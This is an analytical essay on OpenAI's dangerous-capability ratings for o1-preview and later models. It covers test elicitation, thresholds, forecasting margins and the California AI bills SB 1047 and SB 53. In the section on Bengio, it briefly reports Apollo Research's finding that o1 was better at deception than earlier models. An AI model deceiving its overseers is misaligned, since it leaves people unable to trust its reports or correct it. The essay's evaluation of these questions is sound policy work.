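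The gains from biology software were less consistent, and a model is less likely to fail a multiple-choice exam for reasons unrelated to its knowledge, since it only has to choose an option. So OpenAI's written tests probably understated the models' knowledge by less than its agent tests understated their ability to carry out tasks.

A percentage on a test also measures the gap poorly, because a model near the top of an easy test has little room to improve. The UK institute avoids this problem by comparing the gap to a five- to twenty-fold difference in training compute. By that measure, testers who neglect elicitation are in effect testing a considerably smaller model than the one they are about to release.

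None of these figures includes the effect of training for a specific dangerous task, because OpenAI didn't publish results with and without it. The persuasion research gives a partial idea of that effect, since Hackenburg and colleagues used extra training to make a small open-weight model about 50% more persuasive. Persuasion may respond to training more readily than virology or hacking, because researchers can safely collect thousands of examples of success and failure.

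## How close the models were to High

A model's release can be unsafe even if its test scores are accurate. The threshold for High may be misplaced, so that a model can help cause serious harm before reaching it. Even with a well-placed threshold, a model may be so close that a small improvement after launch is enough to reach it. Better elicitation would make the scores more accurate, but it wouldn't fix either problem.

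### How much outsiders could check

OpenAI's staff compared test scores with indicator thresholds, and the Safety Advisory Group then decided the risk level. OpenAI's 2023 framework left the details of the tests to the scorecard, and the sample scorecard had "X%" in place of numbers. The real cards included scores but rarely thresholds, and the o1-preview card had no thresholds at all.

Readers can sometimes estimate where the threshold between two ratings was. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated o3-mini Low and deep research Medium, and it published deep research's scores on the hacking challenges with and without web browsing. In the scores below, models had 12 attempts at each challenge.

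| Line | Best scores below it | Lowest scores above it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | College 21%, professional 21% (o3-mini) | College 55%, professional 47% (deep research without browsing) |
| High | College 91%, professional 70% (deep research with browsing) | None at the time |

These ranges are wide, and they assume that OpenAI used a fixed cut-off on a fixed test. By July 2025 it had replaced many of the challenges, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). An unchanged threshold would have become much harder to reach, but OpenAI didn't say whether it had adjusted the threshold.

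In biology, no single cut-off score on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the test of faulty laboratory instructions, is consistent with OpenAI's decisions. In April 2025, a version of o3 that had web access and didn't refuse requests scored 43%, just above the median expert's 42%, but OpenAI (2025) still judged o3 to be below High. In July, ChatGPT Agent scored below 42%, and OpenAI treated it as High. By then, OpenAI had lowered o3's score to below ChatGPT Agent's after removing more contaminated answers, but the Safety Advisory Group presumably saw the 43% score in April.

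OpenAI may have had another threshold for the long-form biorisk questions. In three system cards in a row, it noted that its models had scored above 20% on every stage of creating a threat. The repetition suggests that 20% was significant, though OpenAI never said why.

Outsiders could repeat the tests that used public questions, at least on the released model. They couldn't use the version without safety training or see the private questions. They also couldn't learn which results the group had found decisive, or whether its members had disagreed. So an outsider might catch a wrong score, but couldn't show that OpenAI had misapplied its own thresholds.

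Publishing the pass marks wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so security is a poor reason to keep them secret. A better reason is that readers might mistake a pass mark for the whole decision, when the group also has to allow for faulty tests. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, and the group then makes a "holistic judgment" or asks for more research. But setting a threshold in advance restrains a company much less if nobody outside can tell whether the company later changed it.

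Independent auditors could have checked this for the public. In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised audits of its scorecard tests. In the 2025 version, it promises outside evaluation of a model's abilities only if it thinks the model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

### Was High set too far up?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviews AI companies' safety practices, found OpenAI's High thresholds alarmingly high and thought the Medium ones didn't matter. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels in April 2025, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work.

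For biology, the High rating described a model that would let someone with one introductory course create a weapon. A model that capable is already dangerous, and a threshold meant to prevent harm would normally be set lower.

GPT-4o's uplift trial gives a rough idea of how much help OpenAI accepted from a model it rated Low for biological risk. Luca Righetti read OpenAI's chart as showing that novices scored 20–30% on the written biology tasks with the internet alone and 50–70% with GPT-4o, while experts with the internet scored 30–50%. Stein-Perlman also thought the chart showed a clear boost, which OpenAI hadn't mentioned in the text.

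A novice who doubles their score and surpasses the experts has received "meaningfully improved assistance" in any ordinary sense. OpenAI could fairly reply that a good written plan isn't enough to let a novice create a threat, but that reply depends almost entirely on laboratory skill, which OpenAI hadn't tested with people.

The models look even further from High in cybersecurity. Deep research solved 91% of the college-level challenges without reaching High, though it got some of that score by looking up published solutions. That leaves very little room for higher scores on this test to show that a model is nearing High. OpenAI acknowledged that each challenge represents only a small part of a real operation, and it planned more realistic tests.

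OpenAI introduced two tests in April 2025, both simulated attacks on computer networks. Neither o3 nor o4-mini completed either attack, even with hints, unless OpenAI gave it part of the solution in code. These failures are better evidence that a model is below High than a contest score, because the tasks resemble the real danger and one of the networks was deliberately easy.

There was a case for leaving the High threshold where it was. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, from June 2025, OpenAI described training its models to give the public general biological insights while withholding detail that a novice could misuse. It considered step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting risky in the wrong hands, but biologists need that kind of help far more often than terrorists do. Applying the same rule to o1-preview would have made it less useful to many scientists,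 and the later laboratory trial with novices suggests that the safety benefit would have been modest.

The strongest complaint about the High threshold is that OpenAI set no requirements for models below it. OpenAI could have kept the threshold where it was and required closer monitoring for Medium models, which it later adopted voluntarily.

### No stated margin and no published forecast

The 2023 framework didn't say how far below High a model had to be. Its rules for High applied if OpenAI reached that level or was "forecasted to reach" it, which would provide a margin if the forecasts were good. OpenAI promised research on how dangerous abilities grow with scale, and an internal "preparedness roadmap" to give it time to build safeguards. It may well have made such forecasts for the 2024 models, but it didn't publish any in their system cards.

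A model can become more capable after release even if the model itself doesn't change. Righetti gave the example of a Google security team that built an elaborate set-up around GPT-4 Turbo several months after its launch, which raised the model's scores on a cyberattack benchmark from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%. A ten-point margin would not have covered a gain that large.

Righetti also pointed out that Anthropic had published a forecast for Claude 3. The model hadn't triggered any of the company's hard CBRN tests, but Anthropic estimated a 30% chance that it would trigger at least one within three months.

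Suppose the chance that a model triggers a test stays at 30% in every three-month period until it triggers one. The chance that it triggers none is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, over six months and 0.7⁴, or about 24%, over a year. So a model that passed every safety check at launch would have roughly a three-in-four chance of failing one within a year.

The company can also use the forecast to decide when to test again. If it will accept at most a 10% chance that the model crosses the threshold unnoticed, it must retest after t months, where 0.7^(t/3) = 0.9. This gives t ≈ 0.9 months, or a little under four weeks.

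The constant rate is probably too pessimistic, because people tend to find the easy improvements first. A model could also trigger one test without becoming dangerous. Still, readers could dispute Anthropic's 30%, while OpenAI told its readers only that o1-preview was below High in September 2024, without estimating how long that would last.

OpenAI ran these models on its own servers, so it could accept a smaller margin below High if it kept testing them. In 2023 it promised to repeat its evaluations whenever effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. That promise covers new models more fully than new ways of using existing ones. The 2025 framework adds a promise to watch for better elicitation methods and reassess as needed.

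Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities are "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. That phrase is vague too, but a model "on the cusp" would have trouble meeting the standard. OpenAI's rule let the company release any model that hadn't reached High, however close it was.

According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that requires its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic released the model with those safeguards in May 2025, two months before OpenAI made a similar decision.

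### Did Medium overstate the danger?

In a July 2025 post quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak disputed the view that AI models only repeated what anyone could find with a search engine. He allowed that this may have been true in 2024, but said it no longer was. That was a significant concession, because OpenAI had rated o1-preview Medium in 2024 for helping experts more than existing resources did.

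OpenAI's own results suggest that Barak conceded too much. In its comparisons, o1-preview usually produced more accurate answers than experts who had searched for the facts, even though those facts may all have been online.

A more careful version of the objection is that experts gained only speed, and OpenAI held a similar view. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reported that OpenAI considered the risk "only" medium partly because such experts already know a great deal. According to the 2023 framework, a Medium model might also let people learn critical information faster than existing resources allow.

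The rating didn't exaggerate OpenAI's findings, because the definition of Medium had included faster learning from the start. Someone who thinks that speed is harmless is objecting to that definition. Speed probably matters somewhat, since a small group with one expert may give up on a project that takes years, or the police may discover it before it is finished. Without timings, nobody can say whether o1-preview saved the experts who used it an afternoon or a month.

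Another, more cynical explanation draws on an argument by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna that warnings about catastrophic AI can feed the hype by making the technology sound more powerful than it is. A Medium rating fits this suspicion fairly well, because it sounded serious enough to make headlines but carried no penalty for OpenAI.

But OpenAI's behaviour doesn't quite fit the theory. It published GPT-4o's scorecard three months late and called the result borderline, which would be odd if the rating were meant as advertising. A High rating brought costs and worse publicity. Fortune (2025) opened its report on ChatGPT Agent by suggesting that the product might make it easier to build a biological weapon. It also stated as fact that the model could give novices meaningful help, although OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence of this. A rating can also be correct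 even if the company had a selfish reason for giving it, so the expert comparisons are better evidence about the rating than guesses about OpenAI's motives.

The later trials with novices don't settle the matter either, because Medium concerns experts. Measuring how much o1-preview helped experts would require a trial in which trained biologists worked on a harmless substitute task with and without the model.

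### From Medium to High in ten months

OpenAI's statements about biology became steadily more worried after o1-preview.

| Date | Model or statement | OpenAI's position | Days before the first High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | Medium | 308 |
| 25 February 2025 | Deep research | Medium, but "on the cusp" of High | 142 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High, with the same warning | 92 |
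| 18 June 2025 | Public forecast | Upcoming models will reach High; o3 still below | 29 |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Treated as High | 0 |

In the February and April cards, OpenAI expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future", and they did so within five months of the first prediction. In June it added that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

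The revised definition of High, with its 2021 baseline, can't fully explain the July decision, because OpenAI had already applied that definition to o3 in April and rated the model below High.

ChatGPT Agent did not make a great leap either. It performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, according to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*. OpenAI treated it differently on the grounds that recent improvements might each look minor but together could carry a model over the High threshold. Suppose five releases in a row each gain three points on a test with a five-point margin of error. No release is clearly better than the one before, but the last is 15 points above where the series began. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor could miss the total gain.

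The outside evidence was mixed. Eight people from SecureBio tested a version of the agent that didn't refuse requests. They found it roughly level with o3, but better on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions of this kind, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* cited this result as a sign of greater risk.

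Ten questions is a small sample. A model with o3's average success rate on them would get at least four right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any model that makes different mistakes.

Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with the agent and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought it could help graduate students a lot. But they thought an undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and that the agent's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

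The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Its *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for choosing High without definitive evidence and called this a model for the industry. OpenAI deserves the praise for the agent's July launch, because it didn't wait for proof that someone could misuse the agent. It had warned the public in February, and by June it had put early versions of its new safeguards on o3 and other models that it still considered below High.

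The same facts cast doubt on the earlier decisions. If the agent was close enough to High to need the full safeguards, then o3 very probably was too, and people had been using it for three months. OpenAI said in July that its previous models had already been on the cusp of High. If it had treated any model on the cusp as High, it would have had to hold back deep research in February until it had adequate safeguards. The margin for those models was too thin, even if no harm resulted.

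This is less clear for o1-preview and the finished o1, because their distance from the first model that OpenAI treated as High varies from test to test.

| Biology test | o1, December 2024 (Medium) | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 (treated as High) | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio virology, multiple choice | 59% | No higher than earlier models | Average 40% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | About 23% | Higher than any earlier model, but below 42% | Median expert 42% |
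| Gryphon tacit knowledge | Above 57% | Between 63% and 80% | Median expert 57%, consensus 80% |

On the virology test alone, o1 was about as close to High as the agent. ProtocolQA Open-Ended suggests a real gap between them, and it is probably the better guide because it isn't multiple choice. The agent could also browse the web, run code and combine sources over many steps, and SecureBio thought this gave it some new abilities that a malicious user would value.

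A newer model's rating is weak evidence about an older one. o1-preview's margin only had to cover mistakes in testing and whatever people might later get out of o1-preview itself, not everything OpenAI would build over the next ten months. Those ten months are better evidence about how long OpenAI had to prepare safeguards after the first Medium rating. It had enough time to get them ready for July, but with models improving at that pace, it couldn't have started much later.

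When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model as High in biology for the same precautionary reason, again without definitive evidence. It was still treating new models as High in August 2026. In 2024, OpenAI kept a model at Medium unless the evidence persuaded it that the model had reached High. From July 2025, being close to High could be enough. o3 would probably have been High by the later standard. Whether o1-preview would have been depends on how close a model has to be, which OpenAI has never quantified.

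## The o1 rating as evidence in the 2024 argument over AI law

When OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium for CBRN on 12 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California was deciding whether to sign Senate Bill 1047, which addressed the risks of the most advanced AI. The legislature had passed it in late August. Newsom had until 30 September to decide, according to the law firm Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024).

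SB 1047 regulated how companies develop and test their models, as Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained, while other state bills mostly dealt with harmful uses of AI, such as misinformation or discrimination. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. The bill prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. It also required a yearly independent audit from 2026 and let the attorney general sue developers who broke the rules.

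GPT-4o's Medium rating for persuasion had little relevance to this bill, which listed dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI systems acting with little supervision. o1-preview received the first Medium rating for one of those dangers.

### Who cited the rating

Within days, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, connected the new model with the urgent need for legislation like SB 1047, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk*. Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons, comes with ‘medium risk’* (2024) also presented the bill as a response to the rating, but its headline claimed much more than OpenAI's finding that the model could help experts plan.

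Bengio had supported the bill before OpenAI released o1. In a letter dated 7 August, Bengio and Hinton (2024) urged Newsom to back it. A week later, Bengio (2024) argued in Fortune that the public couldn't rely on companies to put safety first because their profit motive was too strong. His argument didn't depend on the o1 rating, which later gave him a new example.

Bengio cited more than the CBRN rating. In Business Insider's *AI 'godfather' says OpenAI's new model may be able to deceive* (2024), he responded mainly to Apollo Research's finding that o1 was better at deception than earlier OpenAI models. He called for much stronger safety tests and said that "regulatory oversight is necessary right now". Deception had no category of its own on OpenAI's scorecard, so the CBRN rating was irrelevant to this part of the argument.

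The most direct use of the rating was on 17 September, when Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a US Senate subcommittee that o1 was "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk". Saunders had left OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there, and his account of what o1 could do closely follows the published system card. "First" is true of OpenAI's ratings but less clearly true of the risk itself, since OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 had already hinted at a small benefit.

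Saunders argued that developers might miss an ability like this without rigorous testing, not that o1 was too dangerous to release. OpenAI had pioneered some of that testing, Saunders said, but had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour and might miss something worse in a later model. Saunders therefore asked for third-party tests before and after deployment, with the results shared.

The hearing concerned federal law, and Saunders's written testimony doesn't mention SB 1047. In *Transcript*, Hendrix (2024) recorded that Saunders told the senators OpenAI wasn't ready for models at its own High level, models that could help novices create biological weapons. Saunders favoured rules that apply only once tests show a dangerous ability, and noted that companies had adopted frameworks of this kind but no law enforced them. In effect, Saunders wanted Congress to make something like the Preparedness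 Framework binding.

The Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund had co-sponsored SB 1047, discussed the rating in *AI Safety Newsletter #42* after Newsom's decision. The newsletter acknowledged that Medium triggered none of OpenAI's safety commitments, but correctly warned that High "may not be far off", especially for CBRN. It covered o1 and the governor's decision as separate stories and didn't argue that the rating should have changed the decision.

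### The case that voluntary testing had worked

The same rating can also support the argument that SB 1047 was unnecessary. Without a law requiring it, OpenAI looked for a dangerous ability before release, found a limited one, told the public and stayed within its own rules. OpenAI made part of this argument when it told Business Insider that o1-preview was safe under the Preparedness Framework and rated medium on its "cautious scale". Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the Financial Times that the company was being particularly cautious with o1, according to Benzinga. In these reported remarks, neither OpenAI nor Murati said that SB 1047 was unnecessary.

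The episode is weak evidence for voluntary testing, though, because a Medium rating burdened OpenAI so little. OpenAI's precautionary decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as High is a better example for opponents of regulation.

OpenAI (2024) objected to SB 1047 in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August, three weeks before it released o1-preview. It argued that CBRN risks are a matter of national security and belong with federal agencies, which have the expertise, and that states would weaken the national effort if they competed with those agencies for scarce specialists. OpenAI also warned that the bill might drive companies out of California, and cited the voluntary commitments that it and other AI companies had made to the White House as a valuable framework. A day later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate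 federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

A higher biological rating doesn't rebut the argument about national security and may even strengthen it, because a more serious weapons risk makes federal expertise more important. But it weakens the claim that regulation was premature. The federal alternative also had a gap, because testing depended on the companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate hearing that the agreement's success would depend on details such as timing and access.

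### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, 17 days after OpenAI published the rating. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentioned neither o1 nor any company's test results.

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold, which was based on a model's cost and computing power. He wrote that such rules could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. The bill's strict standards also applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting, and covered basic functions if a large system performed them. Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", informed by an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

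In the message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He thus rejected OpenAI's view that only the federal government should regulate catastrophic risks.

OpenAI's ratings were the kind of evidence Newsom asked for, and in one respect they supported the veto. The small o1-mini had the same CBRN rating as o1-preview, and the much larger GPT-4.5 later scored lower than o3-mini on most of the preparedness tests. Size was evidently a poor guide to danger among OpenAI's models. The o1 models also improve when they spend longer on a question, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out, and a threshold for training compute doesn't count that time. OpenAI didn't disclose what o1 cost to train, so we can't tell whether the bill would have covered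 it.

But Newsom overstated the contrast between regulating by size and regulating by risk. Under SB 1047, size determined which developers had to test their models, and whether they could then release them depended on the risk. thezvi added in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

The objection about small models is harder to answer. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have remained, adjusted only for inflation. The bill would not have covered a cheap model that helped people make weapons unless its developer had built it from a covered one.

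### From a Medium rating to a new law

The remarks by Bengio and Saunders suggest an argument that the rating was a reason to sign SB 1047. It needs four premises.

Premise 1: OpenAI reported that the risk from its models was rising.

Premise 2: OpenAI's report was reliable.

Premise 3: Voluntary rules are not enough to control the risk.

Premise 4: SB 1047 would have helped.

The rating is good evidence for premise 1, although the increase was in help for experts and the greater fear was about novices.

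On premise 2, OpenAI's admission about experts is more reliable than its assurance about non-experts. A company's admissions about its product are usually more credible than its assurances, and OpenAI needed this assurance to launch. The published tests also supported the admission better than the assurance.

Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, described the science of measuring AI risks as "extremely immature" and warned that, without independent audits, lawmakers must rely on what companies say about themselves. At the same hearing, Saunders relied on what OpenAI had said about itself. This is consistent with his case for outside testing, because a test that can detect one danger may still be too weak to rule out a greater one. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, argued that flawed assessments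 might create a false sense of security by relying too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. If they are right, doubts about OpenAI's tests are a reason to worry more about the risk, and they strengthen the case for regulation.

The rating gives almost no support to premise 3, because OpenAI followed its voluntary rules in this case. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as Toner's testimony at the Senate hearing. She said Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. She also cited concerns inside OpenAI that the company hadn't fully carried out its safety commitments before launching GPT-4o, which it did a day before a competing Google event. When asked whether Sam Altman had accurately described OpenAI's testing to the Senate, Toner said one could describe it that way, but the real questions were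 how much testing was enough and who decided.

Stronger evidence came in April 2025, when OpenAI said it would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Fortune contrasted this with an earlier promise not to release anything above medium risk. That slightly overstates the change, because the old limit applied only to the rating after mitigation. Still, OpenAI had replaced a rule about the rating with a more flexible one about safeguards, and it could do so without anyone's permission, whereas changing SB 1047 would have required a vote by the legislature.

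Several of the bill's provisions addressed weaknesses in OpenAI's evidence. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Their protocols had to state requirements objectively, so that a third party could readily check compliance, which would have made it harder to rely on unstated cut-offs. The protocols also had to explain how the tests allowed for later changes to a model, including new tools and the removal of safeguards.

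The public would have seen only part of this. Developers could have redacted the published protocols and audit reports, and the bill didn't require them to publish the test records. Their first statement of compliance to the attorney general wouldn't have been due until 30 days after release, too late to affect the launch. Better records also wouldn't have shown how much a chatbot helps a novice in a laboratory, which would have taken new experiments to measure.

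The bill probably wouldn't have blocked a model like o1-preview either. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and much of o1's help was organising and explaining published material. A court might have treated individual troubleshooting advice differently. But if OpenAI was right that o1-preview couldn't enable novices, it would have had a strong argument that the risk was not "unreasonable".

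### Does citing ratings discourage candour?

No law required OpenAI to publish its scorecards. If campaigners quote every worrying rating in support of laws that OpenAI opposes, the company has a reason to test less thoroughly, describe the results more mildly or stop publishing them. Saunders attached to the testimony an open letter in which current and former AI company employees wrote that companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They added that companies had only weak obligations to share information about risks with governments and none to share it with civil society.

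Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One tests its model carefully and reports a Medium risk, while the other runs no tests. A law that applies only to models their developers have rated as risky would regulate the first company and exempt the second.

SB 1047 largely avoided this problem because its threshold depended on computing power and cost. Whether OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium or published no rating would not have changed whether the bill covered it. This is an advantage of the crude threshold that Newsom criticised. Regulating models by their actual risk requires someone to measure that risk, and a company that measures its own models has an interest in a low result.

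Once the bill covered a model, it too relied on the developer's assessment, but it gave developers some reasons to be thorough. A court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care could consider how rigorously the company had investigated the risk. The bill also protected employees who reported problems to the attorney general. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or $10 million if the compute cost $100 million. But a thorough assessment would also create documents that the attorney general could use against the company.

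OpenAI's later behaviour doesn't clearly show that it became less candid. After it dropped the Medium level, a new model with o1-preview's abilities would no longer receive a distinct warning label. But three months later, OpenAI's announcement about ChatGPT Agent was more alarming than any Medium rating.

Competition may limit both secrecy and openness. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, told the Senate hearing about a technology industry metaphor in which regulators are a bear that eats the slowest company, so each company only needs to stay ahead of the worst one. By that logic, a company has little reason to publish much more than its rivals but doesn't want to be the only one publishing nothing.

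### The California report and SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for the empirical analysis he thought the bill had lacked. The group included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, in June 2025, used the companies' results as evidence of risk. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener, the report stated that the companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

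The experts also wrote that the evidence of CBRN risks "for novices" had grown since their draft in March. o1-preview's rating couldn't have supported that statement, because it concerned expert users. But by June they could also draw on OpenAI's "on the cusp" warnings and Anthropic's precautions with Claude Opus 4. They recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify", which suits such evidence because a company's admission of risk can justify an independent check even if its tests are imperfect.

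In September 2025 the legislature passed SB 53, also by Wiener, and Newsom signed it. The law drew on the report and required publication. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists "expert-level assistance" with CBRN weapons among the ways a model could contribute to such a risk.

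| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (passed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Publish, with redactions | Publish, with redactions |
| Risk assessment | Keep detailed test records and report the outcome to the attorney general | Publish, with redactions |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report critical incidents within 15 days |
| Unreasonably dangerous model | Release prohibited | No duty to reduce the risk |

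The last row shows the main complaint in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Under SB 53, a company could identify a catastrophic risk, publish its assessment as required and have no duty to do anything about the risk. In this respect SB 53 resembles OpenAI's 2023 rules for Medium models.

Compulsory publication makes it harder for a company to stay silent, but the company can still choose weak tests. Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. If a company's legal duties are based on its own promises, it has a reason to promise less. Anthropic nevertheless supported the bill, while OpenAI opposed it and again argued for a national policy, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

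By June 2026 the companies themselves were arguing that rising risk called for safeguards. Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026) reports that the heads of the three companies jointly asked Congress for safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons. OpenAI's position was consistent with its 2024 letter, which had objected to state control of CBRN risks and supported federal action.

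By then New York and Illinois, like California, had frontier AI safety laws. Later in 2026 the lawmakers behind all three laws called on companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. In Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, they asked for independent verification of the agreement so that the public would not have to rely on the companies' own reports.
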